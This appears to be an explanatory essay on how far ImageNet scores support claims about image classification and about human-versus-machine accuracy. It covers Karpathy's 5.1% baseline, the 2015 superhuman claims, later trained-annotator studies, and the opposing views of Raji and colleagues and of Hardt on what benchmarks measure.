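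ImageNet's list of 1,000 labels has no entry for "none of these". A model shown a pet ferret or a mixed-breed dog has to name a wild species or a pure breed to be marked correct, and it gets no credit for detecting that a photograph shows nothing on the list. Most things outside the benchmark are not on the list, so a useful program has to decline to answer when no label fits.

The difficulty also depends on the wrong answers available, as GPT-4o's near-perfect score with only three random alternatives showed.

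Each ImageNet image has a single label, even if it shows objects from several classes. Shankar and colleagues show a wedding photograph with a groom, a gown, a suit and a bow tie in the foreground, all ImageNet-1k classes. The original label is "picket fence", for the fence behind the couple, so a model that answers "gown" is marked wrong.

Top-5 scoring makes up for this by allowing five guesses, but it creates other distortions. In the schnauzer example from Freiesleben and Zezulka, a list with the correct label and four absurd guesses counts as correct, while a list of sensible guesses that leaves out the correct label counts as wrong. Shankar and colleagues point out that ImageNet-1k has five turtle classes, so a network that can recognise a turtle but can't tell one kind from another can list all five. It would score 100% on those classes in top-5 accuracy and about 20% in top-1. Guessing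 this way hardly helps with dogs, because five random guesses among about 120 breeds include the right one only 4% of the time.

Multi-label accuracy avoids both problems. Across the 72 models that Shankar and colleagues tested, it was typically 8.9 points higher than top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points lower than top-5. The ranking of the models changed little.

### One person against GoogLeNet

The best-known figure for human accuracy on ImageNet, a top-5 error of 5.1%, comes from one person, Andrej Karpathy, a member of the Stanford lab that ran the challenge. Russakovsky and colleagues wanted a human result to compare with GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner. They built a web page that showed a test photograph next to the list of 1,000 classes, with 13 example pictures for each class, and let the user click on five classes. Karpathy described the experience in *What I learned from competing against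 a ConvNet on ImageNet* (2014).

Karpathy practised on 500 validation images and then labelled 1,500 test images. The published figures imply that Karpathy missed 76 of them and GoogLeNet missed 102. Karpathy alone was right on 72 images and GoogLeNet alone on 46. By the rule for paired comparisons given earlier, the standard error of Karpathy's 26-image lead is √118, or about 11 images, so the lead is unlikely to be luck.

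A second annotator, who had practised on only 100 images, missed 12.0% of 258 images, while GoogLeNet missed 5.8% of the same images. In nearly half of these misses, the annotator had not thought of the correct class. "Human accuracy" on ImageNet therefore depends heavily on how long the person has studied the 1,000 labels.

Russakovsky and colleagues also sorted the mistakes by cause. The main causes were:

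| Cause of the miss | Karpathy | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Similar breeds or species | 28 | 7 |
| Unaware that the class was on the list | 18 | 0 |
| Several objects in the picture | 12 | 24 |
| Object small or thin | 0 | 22 |
| Colours or contrast altered by a filter | 0 | 13 |
| Painting, toy, statue or other likeness | 0 | 6 |

The first two rows account for 46 of Karpathy's 76 misses. If he had memorised the 1,000 labels and known all the breeds, he would have missed about 30 images, or 2%. Most of GoogLeNet's misses were ones that people don't make, such as failing to see an ant on a flower stem.

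### The claims of 2015

In February 2015 a team at Microsoft Research combined six networks and reached a top-5 error of 4.94% on the official test set. Its paper, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), calls this the first published result to surpass humans on the challenge. Google soon reported 4.8% and made a similar claim.

Microsoft's error rate was 0.16 percentage points lower than Karpathy's. Karpathy's figure comes from 1,500 images, which gives it a standard error of about 0.57 points and a 95% interval of roughly 4.0% to 6.2%. That interval is too wide to tell which of the two was better, even if one person could represent all humans.

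The Microsoft team wrote that its result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects. Its network missed 49% of the test images of letter openers and 38% of those of spotlights.

*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) scored networks more generously by showing Mechanical Turk workers the images that a ResNet-101 had got wrong, together with the network's guesses. Counting the guesses that the workers accepted cut the network's top-5 error from 6.44% to 1.94%, and the paper concludes that ImageNet is almost solved if top-5 accuracy is what matters. The 1.94% can't be compared with Karpathy's 5.1%, because nobody rechecked Karpathy's wrong answers in the same way. Tsipras and colleagues also later found that workers readily accept wrong labels when someone proposes them.

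### Five people and a fairer score

Shankar and colleagues repeated the comparison with better-prepared people and multi-label scoring. Five of them trained for about two months on 3,000 validation images. They had a 400-page labelling guide and did special exercises on dogs, monkeys and other groups they found hard. A dog-show judge with 20 years of experience helped with the most difficult breeds. The five then spent 28 days labelling the images from the validation set and ImageNetV2.

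On the validation images, the five people scored from 91.9% to 97.3%, and the best network scored 95.5%. All five scored 3 to 9 points higher than the networks of early 2015, so by this measure the claims of that year were premature. The 95% confidence intervals of the best person and the best network of 2020 overlapped.

Accuracy differed by kind of object, which the totals don't show. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the best person was more than 99% accurate on both the validation images and ImageNetV2, while the best network was 95% and 89% accurate, respectively. People made most of their mistakes on animals, especially dogs.

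The mix of classes therefore affects whether the person or the network scores higher. The network's figures imply that it gets about 96% on the animal classes, which make up 41% of the list. If the person who scored 99% on objects is also the one who scored 97.3% overall, that person got about 95% of the animals right. On these figures, the person leads the network by nearly 2 points on the actual list. The lead would be about 3.5 points on a list with 10% animals, and the network would be narrowly ahead on a list with 80%. When the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds in 2012, they shifted the comparison in the networks' favour.

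Networks can make some distinctions that people can't. Tsipras and colleagues found pairs of classes for which annotators accept both labels on images of either class, yet EfficientNet-B7, a strong supervised network, separates some of these pairs well. They think this is because the web searches for the two names returned mostly different pictures. If so, the network has learned which kinds of picture each search returned, and its advantage over people on these pairs reflects familiarity with ImageNet more than better object recognition.

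Shankar and colleagues' design is biased in the other direction, because people partly marked their own work. Three of the five people tested had helped decide which answers were correct, and all five reviewed the new answers the test produced. Shankar and colleagues also warn that training people for longer could raise their scores further.

Networks have improved since then. The model that Vasudevan and colleagues examined in 2022 scored 97.9% on Shankar and colleagues' validation images after reviewers counted its defensible answers as correct, slightly above the best person's 97.3%. The two scores come from different numbers of images and different rounds of review, so they show at most that the model and the person were about equally accurate.

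### Conditions for each kind of claim

Psychologists have faced a similar problem with intelligence tests. They cannot observe intelligence directly, so they infer it from answers to puzzles and then have to justify the inference. They say a test has construct validity if its scores support conclusions about the trait it is meant to measure.

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the idea to benchmarks. In their account, a test isn't valid or invalid in itself. Only particular conclusions are, depending on the evidence for the assumptions behind them. They list the assumptions that different conclusions need:

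| Conclusion about a model's error rate or rank | Conditions |
|---|---|
| It holds for new images of the same kind | The model is independent of the test images; the images are independent draws from one population; there are enough of them |
| It holds on other tests of the same task | Results are similar on related problems and collections, and under other ways of scoring |
| It holds for the task in general | The test captures the essentials of the task; its images represent the classes; the score reflects doing the task well |
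| It shows how useful the model is in an application | The score reflects the costs of mistakes; the test matches the needs of the application |

They judge that ImageNet's rankings pass the test in the second row but its error rates fail it. They also find problems in the third row, including the weight given to dog breeds, the use of a single label per image, and the schnauzer case. They conclude that a higher ImageNet score can nevertheless indicate progress in image classification.

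The step from rankings to image classification in general is the weakest part of this argument. According to their own table, a claim about rank needs the conditions in the third row as much as a claim about error rates does. People have not agreed on what image classification covers beyond the tests built for it, so "better at image classification" can mean little more than "better on most of those tests", and most of them use photographs from the web.

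### The museum and the mistake

Raji, Bender and colleagues reject the general claim in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title refers to a 1974 *Sesame Street* book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

They argue that an ability such as "visual understanding" has no boundary, while a dataset is a finite set of pictures that particular people gathered at a particular time from what was easy to get. If ImageNet tested general vision, they would expect its builders to have chosen the classes systematically, or from a theory of what seeing involves. Instead, the classes range from specific dog breeds to broad notions such as "New Zealand beach", a class the organisers had dropped in 2011. They say that making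 the dataset bigger would not help, just as adding rooms would not make the museum complete.

They also object to comparing accuracy percentages across tasks, citing the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff. An accuracy of 80% may be good enough for classifying irises, but judging whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat might require 99% or more.

Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks but have each one test a concrete task in a stated setting. To assess broader abilities, they suggest other methods, such as test cases designed around particular skills, audits for harm to particular groups, and close study of a system's errors.

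Moritz Hardt, a co-author of several of the studies described earlier, accepts most of these complaints but draws a different lesson. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) lists the usual criticisms, including that test scores are misleading, "especially when comparing humans and machines". In an essay on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he works, he repeats the list and adds: "All of this is true." He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Under the textbook rules of statistics, test data should stay locked away, but researchers put it on the internet and competed on it for years. This should have failed, yet the field advanced.

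Hardt's explanation is that benchmarks work by ranking models. Accuracies change even between similar datasets, but the order of models mostly stays the same, so he calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. He doesn't think this will continue automatically. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes him as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

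### Where they disagree

Hardt disagrees with Raji and colleagues about whether an arbitrary list of classes makes a test uninformative. The best evidence is the experiment by Salaudeen and Hardt, in which six network designs kept the same accuracy ranking on a different list of nouns, also illustrated with web pictures. That would be surprising if ImageNet accuracy reflected only skill at telling its own classes apart. An arbitrary list can still be a usable sample of classes, as long as other lists require the same skills.

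For images that don't come from the web, the evidence favours Raji and colleagues. Hardt writes that the better a model is on ImageNet, the better it is elsewhere, but Fang and colleagues found that a better ImageNet score brought little or no gain on eye scans, skin lesions and camera-trap pictures. Hardt's claim and Freiesleben and Zezulka's conclusion about rankings should therefore be limited to web images. Freiesleben and Zezulka don't discuss Fang and colleagues' results.

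They also disagree about how competition affected the field. Raji and colleagues think that chasing the top score narrowed research to whatever raised that score, while Hardt credits the same competition with the advances of the 2010s. Both could be right, and no experiment can settle the question, because nobody can rerun the decade without ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt's experiment comes closest, but all six designs it tested had already succeeded on ImageNet, so it can't show whether researchers abandoned a design that would have done better on some other test.

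The three positions are nearly the same on comparisons between people and networks. The evidence that rankings carry over comes mainly from networks that learned from the same data, so it may not apply to rankings that include people. In Shankar and colleagues' experiment, the ranking of the people and the best network depended on which set of photographs they classified.

Zero-shot and multimodal models raise the same difficulty, because they learned from web data that outsiders can't inspect. Hardt compares them to students who may have prepared for an exam to different degrees, and suggests training every model further on the same task data before ranking them. On ImageNet, however, this would also teach the zero-shot models the mistakes in the labels, which already give supervised models an advantage on the validation set.
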